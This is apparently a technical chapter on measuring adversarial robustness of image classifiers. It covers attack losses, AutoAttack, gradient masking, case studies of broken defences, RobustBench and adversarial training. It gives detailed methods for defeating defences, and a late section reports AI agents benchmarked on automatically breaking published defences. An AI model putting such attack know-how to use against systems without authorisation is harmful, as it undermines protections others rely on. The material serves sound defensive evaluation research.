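### Which loss to raise

A classifier's last layer gives one raw score per class, called a logit. Write zᵢ for the logit of class i. The model turns logits into probabilities with pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ), and the usual training loss, cross-entropy, is −log p_y, where y is the correct class. Its gradient is

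∇CE = (p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ, summed over the wrong classes i.

When the model is nearly certain of the correct answer, p_y is close to 1 and the other probabilities are close to 0, so every term is tiny. If there are two classes and their logits differ by 20, 1 − p_y is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. In 32-bit arithmetic, p_y then rounds to exactly 1 and the first term becomes zero. At much larger gaps, the other terms also round to zero. An ℓ∞ attack uses only the gradient's sign, so a tiny gradient would not by itself stop it, but a gradient of exactly zero would, because it has no sign to follow.

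A developer can cause this by accident. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant doesn't change any prediction, but it makes the model look far more certain. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found a published CIFAR-10 model with 81.3% clean accuracy whose gradient was zero in nearly every entry. A multi-step attack using the cross-entropy loss lowered its accuracy only to 79.7%, while a similar attack using a different loss lowered it to 41.2%.

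Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner proposed a loss in 2017 that avoids the problem:

CW = max zᵢ − z_y, with the maximum over the wrong classes i.

This loss is the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the correct class, so it is positive exactly when the model is wrong. Its gradient is the difference between two logit gradients, with no probabilities that could shrink it to zero. Carlini and Wagner used the loss in a slower attack that also minimised the size of the perturbation, but testers now mostly use it in PGD.

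Cross-entropy has another weakness, which affects models that aren't overconfident. An attacker can raise the cross-entropy by lowering the correct class's probability, even when no wrong class overtakes it. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows two altered versions of one image. In the first, the correct class has a probability of 30.3% and the most likely wrong class has 20.2%, so the attack has failed, with a cross-entropy of 1.196. In the second, the correct class has 34.7% but a wrong class has 57.5%, so the attack has succeeded, yet the cross-entropy is lower, at 1.057.

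The margin loss usually gives the lower robust accuracy. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) compares PGD with both losses on 29 leading models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models. On all 18 models for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the margin loss gave the lower figure, in one case by 5.4 points. On 3 of the 11 ImageNet models, it gave a slightly higher figure.

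The two losses also cause errors on somewhat different images, so running both is better than choosing one. On one adversarially trained network, Liu and colleagues found that PGD with cross-entropy caused errors on 56.6% of the test images, PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss on 56.3%, and the two together on 58.1%. A tester should therefore combine attacks, counting an image as robust only if every attack fails on it.

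### The four parts of AutoAttack

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, builds this advice into a fixed procedure. It runs four attacks with preset settings, so a tester can't weaken the test by tuning the attacks badly.

**APGD on cross-entropy.** Auto-PGD (APGD) sets its step size automatically. It starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed region, and checks its progress at set checkpoints, which in a 100-step run are steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss hasn't improved and the step size hasn't recently changed. After halving, it resumes from the best point so far. The smaller steps shift the search from exploring widely to refining what it has found. Each step also keeps part of the previous step's movement (momentum).

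**APGD on the difference of logits ratio.** Croce and Hein noticed that the Carlini-Wagner loss still depends on the scale of the logits, so extreme scaling could defeat it too. They divided the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits:

DLR = −(z_y − max zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where the maximum again runs over the wrong classes, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest of all the logits. For logits of 8, 6 and 4, with 8 belonging to the correct class, the loss is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying all three by 100 leaves it at −0.5. AutoAttack uses a targeted version and aims in turn at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.

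**FAB.** The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, and the tester then compares the size of that perturbation with the budget. At each step, the attack treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat and moves towards the nearest point on it. In the two-pixel example, the nearest boundary point under the ℓ∞ norm is (0.3, 0.6), at a distance of 0.2. So the attack succeeds at a budget of 0.25, and the same run shows that the model withstands a budget of 0.15.

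**Square Attack.** This part uses only the model's output scores. It changes the colours in a randomly placed square, keeps the change if the model moves closer to an error, and tries again, up to 5,000 times per image. It is weaker than the others on most CIFAR-10 models, but it still works when a model's gradients are useless, known as gradient masking.

Results for three of the CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested show why AutoAttack needs all four of its attacks. The figures are accuracies in per cent, at ℓ∞ budgets of about 8/255.

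| Model | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
| The model with vanishing gradients | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 |
| A 2020 defence | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |

On the first model, any of the gradient attacks would have been enough. On the third model, FAB found no adversarial examples, and the random search beat both versions of APGD by more than ten points. For a tester who has time for only one attack, the targeted DLR version is the best choice, because across 49 models it was never more than 12 points behind the best of the four, while each of the others was at least 59 points behind on some model.

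AutoAttack takes more computation on more robust models, because it stops working on an image once one of its attacks succeeds. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) reports that under the ℓ∞ norm it used 192 forward and backward passes through a model with no robustness and about 6,700 through one with 67.8% robust accuracy. Liu and colleagues needed 112 hours on one graphics processor to test a large ImageNet model. Testers are therefore tempted to shorten the attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports that leaving out FAB and cutting the steps from 100 to 40, among other shortcuts, gave scores about half a point too high. That error is tolerable when comparing two models tested the same way, but not when comparing a new model with published scores.

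### Attacks stronger than AutoAttack

Newer attacks beat AutoAttack, mostly by small margins. In 2024 Xie and colleagues paired a targeted APGD with an attack on the difference between probabilities rather than logits. This lowered robust accuracy further than AutoAttack did on all 29 models, by 0.02 to 0.15 points, in a quarter of the time. When they combined 17 attacks on the ten CIFAR-10 models, robust accuracy was 0.07 to 0.18 points below AutoAttack's figure for nine of them and 0.99 points below it for the tenth.

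SDM, an attack that Liu and colleagues published in May 2026, works in stages. It first lowers the correct class's probability. Then it lowers the second-highest probability, then the third and so on, which leaves more for the leading wrong class. Each stage starts where the previous one ended. On adversarially trained CIFAR networks, SDM alone produced an error rate 0.25 percentage points lower than AutoAttack did, using 15–20% of the computation. Replacing APGD with SDM inside AutoAttack raised the error rate by 0.41 points.

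The largest gains come from Scionis and colleagues, whose July 2026 method runs a set of minimum-distance attacks. They chose the attacks using 17 models and tested them on 13 others, with up to 12,000 passes per image. The robust accuracy they measured was on average 1.5 points lower than AutoAttack's under the ℓ2 norm and 0.6 points lower under ℓ1. Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack's was 0.2 points lower. On one ImageNet model, measured robust accuracy under ℓ2 fell from 20.3% to 15.5%.

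The ℓ2 result calls for caution because none of those 13 models had been trained to resist ℓ2 changes. The study also included five CIFAR-10 networks that had been trained to resist them, and on those five the two methods agreed to within 0.1 points. One of the five had also been trained against ℓ1 and ℓ∞ changes. AutoAttack seems accurate for the norm a model was trained on and less accurate for other norms. The new set has no gradient-free attack, so it can't replace Square on a model whose gradients are misleading.

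A minimum-distance attack also gives the robust accuracy at every budget in one run. This matters because the ranking of models can change as the budget grows. When Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models by AutoAttack over a range of ℓ2 budgets, 17 moved by at least five places.

### Attacks without the gradient

Black-box attacks serve two purposes in a test. They estimate what an outsider could do, and they provide a check on the gradient attacks.

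In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples by running PGD on a substitute model, without querying the real one, and then sends them to the real model. *CARD* used 100-step attacks on substitutes of several designs, some of them adversarially trained. Using varied substitutes helps because nobody knows in advance which one resembles the target. The strongest attack on the substitute isn't always the best choice. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which multi-step attacks transferred worse than single-step ones, and other work that reversed this by guiding the gradients better.

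Score-based attacks use the probabilities or logits that the model returns. The obvious method estimates the gradient by changing one input value at a time and measuring how the score changes. A single step would then take about 3,072 queries on a CIFAR-10 image and 150,528 on an ImageNet one. Random-search attacks such as Square need far fewer queries. With 5,000 queries per image, Square reduced the accuracy of the standard adversarially trained model in the table from 87.1% to 53.1%, about four fifths of the drop that all four attacks caused together. The NIST taxonomy gives a lower figure for recent black-box attacks, typically under 1,000 queries, because many images are misclassified early. Testers allow more queries to reach the images that take longer.

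Decision-based attacks use only the predicted label. They usually start from an input that the model already gets wrong and work back towards the original. In the two-pixel example, the attacker could start at (0, 1), where the score is −1, and repeatedly halve the line between that point and the original (0.5, 0.4). Ten queries locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the line's length, near (0.31, 0.63), which is a change of about 0.225 and within the budget of 0.25. On a real image, the first boundary point found this way is usually much too far from the original. The attacker then tests random points around it to learn which way the boundary slopes, moves along the boundary, and repeats the halving search. Testers commonly allow from 1,000 to a few tens of thousands of queries per image.

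### Choosing the settings

AutoAttack makes most of these choices automatically, but anyone who runs PGD or designs an adaptive attack for a particular defence has to make them by hand.

*Steps.* Adding steps to an attack soon makes little difference. On one adversarially trained network, SDM reduced robust accuracy to 43.1% after 10 steps, 41.7% after 20, 41.4% after 50 and 41.2% after 500. Liu and colleagues found that APGD needs more steps, about 500 in total, before its results settle. An attack with many steps can still be weak. PGD, for example, stops improving early if its step size is badly chosen. To compare two attacks fairly, a tester should give them the same number of forward and backward passes, as *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) does.

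Restarts help most when the search gets stuck, but they take a lot of computation. AutoAttack lowered the published score for all but one of the 49 models. On that model, whose developers had used 180 restarts of 200 steps each, AutoAttack's score was 0.03 points higher than the published one.

*Targets.* Even when any error counts as a success, attacks that aim at particular wrong classes often work better than untargeted ones, because an untargeted search can head early toward a class it never reaches. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, Croce and Hein's targeted DLR attack with nine targets beat the untargeted version with five restarts in 35 of 36 cases, once by 12.5 points. The untargeted version did better on most of the handwritten-digit models.

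The best loss for an attack can depend on the norm. Liu and colleagues tested one defence on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ and caused errors on 53.7% of images with the Carlini-Wagner attack and 48.5% with ordinary PGD. PGD did better under ℓ2, causing errors on 60.4% of images compared with 48.6% for Carlini-Wagner.

A tester can often detect that an attack is too weak by raising the budget. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so true robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, and it should reach zero once the attacker can replace the whole image. In Liu and colleagues' ℓ2 tests on CIFAR-10, PGD caused errors on 98.7% of images at a budget of 2.0 and 99.99% at 3.0, while the Carlini-Wagner attack caused errors on 94.3% and 94.7%. PGD succeeded on nearly all of the roughly 5% of images where the Carlini-Wagner attack failed at 3.0, so the Carlini-Wagner attack was too weak.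 A tester who had run only that attack could have suspected this from how little its error rate rose.

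## Checking that a robustness score is real

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true figure, because the tester counts an image as robust whenever the attack fails to find a harmful change, even if one exists. Computing the true figure is feasible only for small networks. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method stays fast as networks grow. A mathematical proof can give a lower bound, but it is often far below the true figure.

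Attacks miss often enough for this to matter. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing, that most proposed defences soon turned out to rest on incorrect or incomplete evaluations. One working attack is enough to break a defence, so a defender has to show that none exists. The people who run the attacks have usually also built the defence, and when an attack fails they can easily credit the defence rather than look for a mistake in the attack.

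### Gradient masking

The most common cause of a false robustness score is gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradients useless to an attacker but doesn't remove the adversarial examples. The two-pixel model used earlier to illustrate PGD shows how this happens. Its score is 2x₁ − x₂, the input is (0.5, 0.4) and the ℓ∞ budget is 0.25. PGD found an adversarial example in three steps of size 0.1.

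Suppose a developer now adds a final step that rounds the score to the nearest 0.01. This changes hardly any predictions. But the rounded score stays constant between sudden jumps, so its slope is zero at nearly every point. PGD takes the sign of that slope, which is also zero, so the input never moves.

| Attack on the rounded model | Gradient used | Final pixels | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
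| PGD, 3 steps | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.4) | 0.60 |
| PGD, 3,000 steps | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.4) | 0.60 |
| PGD with slopes measured from the outputs | (2, −1) | (0.25, 0.65) | −0.15 |
| PGD that skips the rounding when it computes the gradient | (2, −1) | (0.25, 0.65) | −0.15 |

A tester who ran only the first two attacks would report the model as robust on this input. The third attack changes one pixel at a time and measures the score. The score is 0.70 when x₁ is 0.55 and 0.50 when x₁ is 0.45, so the slope is 0.20/0.10 = 2. The same measurement on x₂ gives −1. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) uses finely rounded outputs to make the same point, that gradient attacks aren't always stronger than attacks that only query the model.

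*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) described three ways a defence's design can spoil the gradient, and gave an attack for each.

*Shattered gradients* are missing or wrong, because the defence contains a step such as rounding or because its arithmetic is numerically unstable. The remedy is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), the fourth attack in the table. The attacker runs the model exactly as it is to get the output, but substitutes a smooth approximation for the troublesome step when computing the gradient. Many defences clean up the image with a function g before classifying it, and g(x) is close to x by design. The attacker can then treat the slope of g as 1 and use

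∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at the point g(x).

Each step of the attack is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. The approximation should be used only to compute the gradient. When Athalye and colleagues also used it to compute the output, the attack worked far less well on one defence and not at all on another.

*Random gradients*, which Athalye and colleagues call stochastic, come from defences that make a random choice each time they run, for example by resizing the image or switching off some neurons. The gradient from one run describes that run's choice, and the next run makes a different one. An attacker can average over k random choices tᵢ at every step:

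∇ₓ E[ f(t(x)) ] ≈ (1/k) · Σ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x)).

This is called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). Ten random choices per step were enough against one of the defences they studied.

*Vanishing and exploding gradients* arise when a defence processes the image in a long loop, feeding each result back in. The gradient through the loop is a product with one factor per pass. Over 50 passes, halving the gradient each time shrinks it by a factor of about 10¹⁵, and doubling it each time enlarges it by the same factor. The attacker can avoid differentiating through the loop by writing the image as x = h(z), with h chosen so that the loop leaves h(z) unchanged, and searching over z instead of x. BPDA also works on some of these defences.

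### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues tested these attacks on all nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed robustness against white-box attackers without a proof. One of the nine proposed a detector for adversarial examples, which its developers did not intend as a defence. The team kept to each paper's own threat model. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, the team's name for gradient masking that results from a defence's design. The attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly.

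| Defence | How it works | Reported accuracy | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | The same, trained on adversarial examples | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | Removes parts of the image and rebuilds them | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | 32.8% | 0% |
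| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards ones that a generative model finds likelier | 46% | 9% |

The budget was an ℓ∞ change of 0.031 (about 8/255), except for the input transformations, which had an ℓ2 limit. The datasets also differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the defences.

The original tests had often stopped too early. One random defence, which switches off neurons, was originally tested with a single gradient step. An attack that used many steps and averaged gradients reduced its accuracy to 0%. The paper on random resizing called an attack over a larger set of random choices "computationally impossible", but EOT did essentially that.

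The second row shows that masking can make a model less robust. Adversarial training alone kept 47% accuracy under attack by Athalye and colleagues, but adding thermometer encoding lowered that figure. The encoding's developers had trained the model against an attack that the encoding hampered, so its training did not include the stronger adversarial examples.

The two papers that didn't rely on masking both used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues couldn't reduce either defense's robustness below the published claim. They examined every paper at the conference that met their criteria, so the share that relied on masking, seven out of nine, is a fair measure of testing standards there in 2018.

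### Thirteen defences with better tests

Researchers responded by testing their defences against adaptive attacks. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defence papers that did so rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr's group then examined thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. They read each paper and its code, wrote down why the defence might fail, and built an attack based on that hypothesis. All thirteen defences did worse than their developers had reported, and none of the attacks needed a new technique.

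They chose the thirteen defences to cover a variety of ideas, so the result doesn't estimate how often defences fail in general. It does show that a paper's claim to have tested against an adaptive attack is weak evidence that its defence is robust. The original evaluations often borrowed their adaptive attacks from earlier work on other defences, with little thought about what the new defence required.

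Better attack settings were almost enough to break one defence, which trains several networks to disagree with one another. Its developers reported 48.4% accuracy under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, using attacks of only ten steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy to 26%. Running 50 steps cut it to 20% and 250 steps to 10%, after which more steps made no difference. Making three attempts per image lowered it to 7%. A different kind of attack, which starts from a distant misclassified image and follows the decision boundary towards the original image, lowered it to 5%, and repeating that attack a few times lowered it to 0%.

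Other evaluations used an objective that didn't match the attacker's goal. One defence gives each class its own detector and keeps a prediction only if the detector for that class accepts the input. The developers' attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes' detectors, but it could do this by raising every detector's score equally, which leaves the prediction unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted each wrong class in turn, raising its detector's score above the others. Accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, below what ordinary adversarial training achieves. They had expected this defence to survive because its developers "seemed to have done everything right".

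Randomness also distorted the evaluation of Mixup Inference, a defence that blends the input with randomly chosen images and averages the model's answers. Its developers had run several weak attacks and averaged the resulting perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues put the blending inside the attack, so that every gradient step took it into account. Accuracy fell from roughly 57% to 43.9%, barely above the 42.5% that the same network achieved without blending.

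Some failures came from details of the code. One defence combined the outputs of many networks through an exponential and a logarithm that cancel mathematically but badly distort the gradient in floating-point arithmetic. Removing both operations and running repeated targeted attacks with a better loss lowered accuracy from 57% to under 5%. In another case, the code for ℓ∞ PGD left out the usual sign operation, an omission the developers said was intentional. As a result, the attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with the cross-entropy loss and over 32% with the margin loss. The two rates normally differ by a few points at most.

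Tramèr and colleagues leave open the possibility that the ideas behind these defences have some value. One defence randomly deletes pixels and reconstructs the image, and a plain network trained on such images kept about 10% accuracy at 8/255 even with the reconstruction removed. That is more than ordinary training gives, though much less than the 35% first reported for the whole defence.

The same errors have kept appearing. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of testing methods, cites two findings from 2025. TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, masks gradients under some training settings. Diffusion purification, which uses an image generator to remove perturbations from the input, lost its apparent robustness once testers computed the gradients correctly and used enough random samples. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that fixed tests also overstate the robustness of defences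 for AI agents that read untrusted text.

### Warning signs

Many of these failures left traces in the papers' own results. Athalye and colleagues and the 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues list results that should be impossible, or nearly so, if the attacks are working:

- Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks. A white-box attacker can run every black-box attack too, so extra knowledge can't make the best available attack worse. If an attack without gradients wins, the gradients are misleading. Thermometer encoding gave this sign in its developers' own tests, where adversarial examples built on a different model cut accuracy to 67% while the white-box attack left it at 80%.
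- One step does as well as many, or better. An iterative attack can correct its direction as it goes, so it should win clearly. If it doesn't, it has probably got stuck or has a bug.
- An unlimited budget doesn't bring accuracy to zero, although the attacker could then replace the whole image. Even an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same flat grey, so no model can do better than guess. The defence with the cancelling logarithm still had nearly 40% accuracy at that budget. Its developers took the falling curve as proof that they were *not* masking gradients.
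- Random search succeeds where gradients fail. Random points normally miss the adversarial examples that a gradient leads to. In the rounded two-pixel model, about 2% of the allowed points are adversarial. A sample of 200 random points would miss them all less than 2% of the time, yet PGD from the original input always does.
- An attack built for the defence does no better than one that ignores it. Knowledge of the defence should help, so equal results suggest that the attacker has used it badly. Mixup Inference showed this sign when its developers combined it with adversarial training.

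Testers sometimes add "more steps change nothing" to this list, but that result has two possible causes. The attack may have worked and converged, which Carlini and colleagues recommend checking by doubling the number of steps. Or the gradient may be masked, so that no step has any effect, as with the 3,000 steps in the two-pixel example. Plotting the loss at each step distinguishes the two. A working attack makes steady progress before it levels off, whereas a masked one stays flat or jumps about. At a budget of 8/255, white-box attacks usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, though one published case needed a million.

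A defence can pass every check and still be weak. Gradient-free attacks do badly against defences that make random choices, so a weak defence of this kind can pass the black-box test, as the pixel-deleting defence did. For randomised defences, Carlini and colleagues suggest fixing the random choices first. If the attack still fails, the attack is broken. Once it works, the tester can gradually restore the randomness and see how much protection it adds. They also suggest removing the defence entirely and confirming that the attack succeeds against the undefended model.

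They call their checklist neither necessary nor sufficient, and warn against following it mindlessly. They included each item because it would have exposed a flaw in some real evaluation, so the checklist catches old mistakes better than new ones. Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu (2021) automated part of this work in *Indicators of Attack Failure*. Their software uses six measurements to detect failing attacks and suggests a repair for each failure. They tried it on more than 15 models in three application areas.

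### RobustBench and the defences it excludes

Designing an adaptive attack for every new model takes expert time, and two experts may design attacks of different strength. RobustBench, a public ranking that Croce and colleagues started in 2020, avoids these problems by giving up some generality. Its maintainers run AutoAttack on each model themselves, at fixed budgets, instead of accepting the developers' figures. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used standard benchmark in the field.

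The ranking admits only models on which a standard attack can be expected to work. Three kinds of defence are therefore excluded:

- Models whose gradient with respect to the input is generally zero, for example because they round their inputs. Gradient attacks can't start on them, and attacks without gradients are weaker. BPDA would help, but somebody has to choose the approximation for each defence.
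- Models that make random choices when they run. The same image can get different answers on different runs, so even the definition of robust accuracy changes, and EOT isn't always enough to attack them.
- Models that run an optimisation loop on each input before answering. Computing gradients through the loop is very difficult or very expensive.

Croce and colleagues accept that randomness can improve robustness and that their rules may bias the ranking. Diffusion purification typically breaks two of the three rules, since it adds random noise and removes it over many passes. A defence's absence from the ranking therefore isn't evidence that it is weak. But the 2025 findings on purification support the maintainers' caution, because the scores were wrong in the same ways the rules are meant to prevent.

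Meeting the rules doesn't guarantee an accurate score either. One admitted model, the 2020 defence in the earlier table of AutoAttack results, keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the input make its output jump. Its developers reported 52.4% robust accuracy, but AutoAttack measured 18.5%. More than ten points of that drop came from Square Attack, AutoAttack's gradient-free part, after the gradient attacks had run. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one, the figure fell to 7.4%. Tramèr and colleagues attacked another network of this design, whose developers claimed 50.0%. They reduced its robust accuracy to 0.16% by averaging the gradient at each step over 20,000 random points around the image.

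AutoAttack now checks for the first warning sign automatically, printing a warning when Square lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below the gradient attacks' result. RobustBench also accepts outside attacks and shows the lowest accuracy anyone has found next to AutoAttack's figure. Someone choosing a model should check for the warning and read the lowest-accuracy column.

### AI agents that break defences

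Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy worked on all thirteen defences. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (ICML 2025) tested this claim with a benchmark called *AutoAdvExBench*. An AI agent (a language model that can write and run code) receives a defence's description and code, and must produce images that defeat the defence. A program scores the attack by measuring the defended model's accuracy on those images, so scoring needs no human judgement.

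The benchmark has two parts. To build the harder one, the team searched 612,495 research papers and narrowed them to 211 that described distinct defences and came with code. Most of that code still wouldn't run after a few hours' work, usually because it needed obsolete software or lacked instructions. The team got the code from 46 papers working, which gave 51 implementations. The easier part has 24 defences from a Google self-study course, whose authors had rewritten published ideas as clean, readable exercises.

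| Attacker | Exercise-style defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |

The first version of the paper, by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), has lower figures. The agent that did best on the exercises broke 75% of them and 13% of the real defences. A different agent did best on the real defences, breaking 21% of them and 54% of the exercises. The figures of 13%, 21% and 37% quoted for this benchmark come from different agents and versions of the paper.

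Messy code probably explains much of the gap, since the exercises use ideas from the same literature. In one test, Carlini and colleagues gave agents the published paper that had already broken a defence, and success hardly improved. The agents apparently struggled to turn a known attack into a working program for unfamiliar code. Human experts face this difficulty too, and Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR defences as attacking them. However, the two sets don't contain matched versions of the same defences, so some of the gap may come from harder defences. Carlini and colleagues also warn that breaking the benchmark's implementation of a defence doesn't prove that the defence itself is broken, because their copy may use poor settings.

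These figures are old for this field. The public logs of the attacks, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, cover OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7, and nobody appears to have published a score for a 2026 model. The closest newer evidence is *Claudini* (2026), which reports that agents improving attacks on language models by trial and error produced algorithms that beat more than 30 existing methods. Those agents didn't have to work out how somebody else's defence worked, so the result can't be used to update the percentage. Still, 37% is more likely to be too low than too high for an attacker with current agents. A developer can run the same kind of agent on a defence before publishing its score.

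## Training image models on adversarial examples

Adversarial training alters images to fool a network throughout its training and teaches the network to label them correctly. Both of the ICLR 2018 defences that withstood the attacks by Athalye and colleagues used it, and every model near the top of RobustBench starts from a network trained this way.

### The objective and the training loop

Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave the method its standard form in 2017. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training*, a survey of the field, write the objective as

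min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

where θ stands for the network's weights and E for the average over the training data. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: with the weights fixed, find the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the developer's problem, which is to choose weights that keep even this worst loss low. The loss stands in for robust accuracy because a count of right and wrong answers has no useful gradient.

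In practice the two problems alternate, batch by batch:

1. Take a batch of training images and move each one to a random point inside the budget.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD on every image.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images, using their original labels, and adjust the weights slightly to lower it.
4. Go to the next batch and attack again from scratch, since images that fooled the old weights may not fool the new ones.

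Some variants reduce the computation needed to find perturbations. Zhao and colleagues describe methods that start from the perturbation found for the same image on the previous pass through the data, so a short attack can build on an earlier one.

Step 3 treats the perturbation as a constant, although it depends on the weights. A theorem by John Danskin justifies this for smooth losses if the attack has found the worst perturbation. PGD only approximates it, so the theorem gives a reason to expect the method to work but doesn't guarantee it.

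### Why the attack has to be strong

A weak attack underestimates the worst-case loss. Training can then lower the measured loss by making the network robust, or merely by making it hard for that particular attack to fool. The second outcome is gradient masking, here produced by training rather than by design.

This problem can become severe in one-step training, which replaces PGD with FGSM because FGSM needs far less computation. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) compares four one-step methods on CIFAR-10, using the same network design and scoring with AutoAttack. All figures are percentages.

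| Training attack | Robust, 4/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Robust, 8/255 | Robust, 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 61.6 | 84.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| FGSM from a random start | 54.9 | 80.1 | 35.8 | 0.0 |
| FGSM after stronger noise | 59.8 | 74.7 | 41.7 | 22.5 |
| The paper's noise-free variant | 62.1 | 79.8 | 42.4 | 25.9 |

Training with plain FGSM works well at a budget of 4/255 but leaves no robustness at 8/255. This collapse, known as catastrophic overfitting, usually happens suddenly, within about one epoch (one pass through the training data). A collapsed network typically labels both the original image and the image after the full FGSM step correctly, but mislabels some point between them, which FGSM training doesn't test. The smaller budget probably avoids the collapse because the loss curves less over a shorter distance.

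Clean accuracy does not reveal the collapse, since the collapsed network has the highest clean accuracy of the four. A developer who trains with one-step attacks should run PGD on some held-out images after every epoch and go back to an earlier copy of the weights if accuracy under PGD drops sharply. A short PGD test is enough to detect a collapse but not to measure robustness accurately. For the noise-free variant at 8/255, accuracy was 51.3% under 50 steps of PGD, nearly nine points higher than under AutoAttack.

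With that precaution, one-step training can make a network nearly as robust as multi-step training does, with less computation. RobustBench lists a robust accuracy of 43.21% for a small 2020 network trained with FGSM from random starts, and 44.04% for Madry's much larger network, which was trained with a multi-step attack.

### TRADES and its weight β

Madry's objective uses only attacked images. In 2019 Hongyang Zhang and colleagues proposed a loss called TRADES that separates being right from being stable:

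loss = CE(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) ).

The first term is cross-entropy on the clean image. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), between the class probabilities p on the clean image and q on the altered one. It is zero when p and q match, and it doesn't involve the label. The attack used in training therefore searches for the change that moves the network's output furthest, whether or not the original output was correct.

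The weight β sets how much clean loss the developer will accept in exchange for stability. For example, two networks on a two-class problem might both assign the correct class a probability of 60% under attack, but one might be much more confident on the clean image.

| | Clean probability | Clean loss | Divergence | Total, β = 1 | Total, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident network | 90% | 0.105 | 0.226 | 0.332 | 1.237 |
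| Cautious network | 70% | 0.357 | 0.022 | 0.378 | 0.465 |

The confident network has the lower training loss at β = 1, but the cautious one has a much lower loss at β = 5. The two losses are equal at a β of about 1.2. A large β therefore pushes a network to spread its probability more evenly across the classes, which causes some errors on clean images.

On RobustBench the original TRADES network scores 53.08%, nine points more than Madry's network of the same design. Not all of that difference can be credited to the loss function.

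### Robust overfitting

In 2020 Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter reported that robustness on new images falls if adversarial training runs too long. Robust accuracy on test images peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment) and then declines, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. Ordinary training on the same images mostly doesn't show this pattern. Unlike the one-step collapse, the decline is gradual, removes only part of the robust accuracy, and occurs even when the training attack is strong.

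Their remedy was to stop training early. The developer sets some images aside, measures robust accuracy on them during training, and keeps the weights from the point where it was highest. With this change alone, Madry's plain objective performed about as well as TRADES. The network they trained this way scores 53.42% on RobustBench, though it is twice as wide as the TRADES network.

A likely cause is a shortage of data. The network has to classify images correctly throughout a region around each training image, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. A large network can memorise those regions without learning anything that carries over to the regions around new images.

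Weight averaging also helps. The developer keeps a second copy of the weights, w̄, updates it after each step with

w̄ ← 0.995 · w̄ + 0.005 · w,

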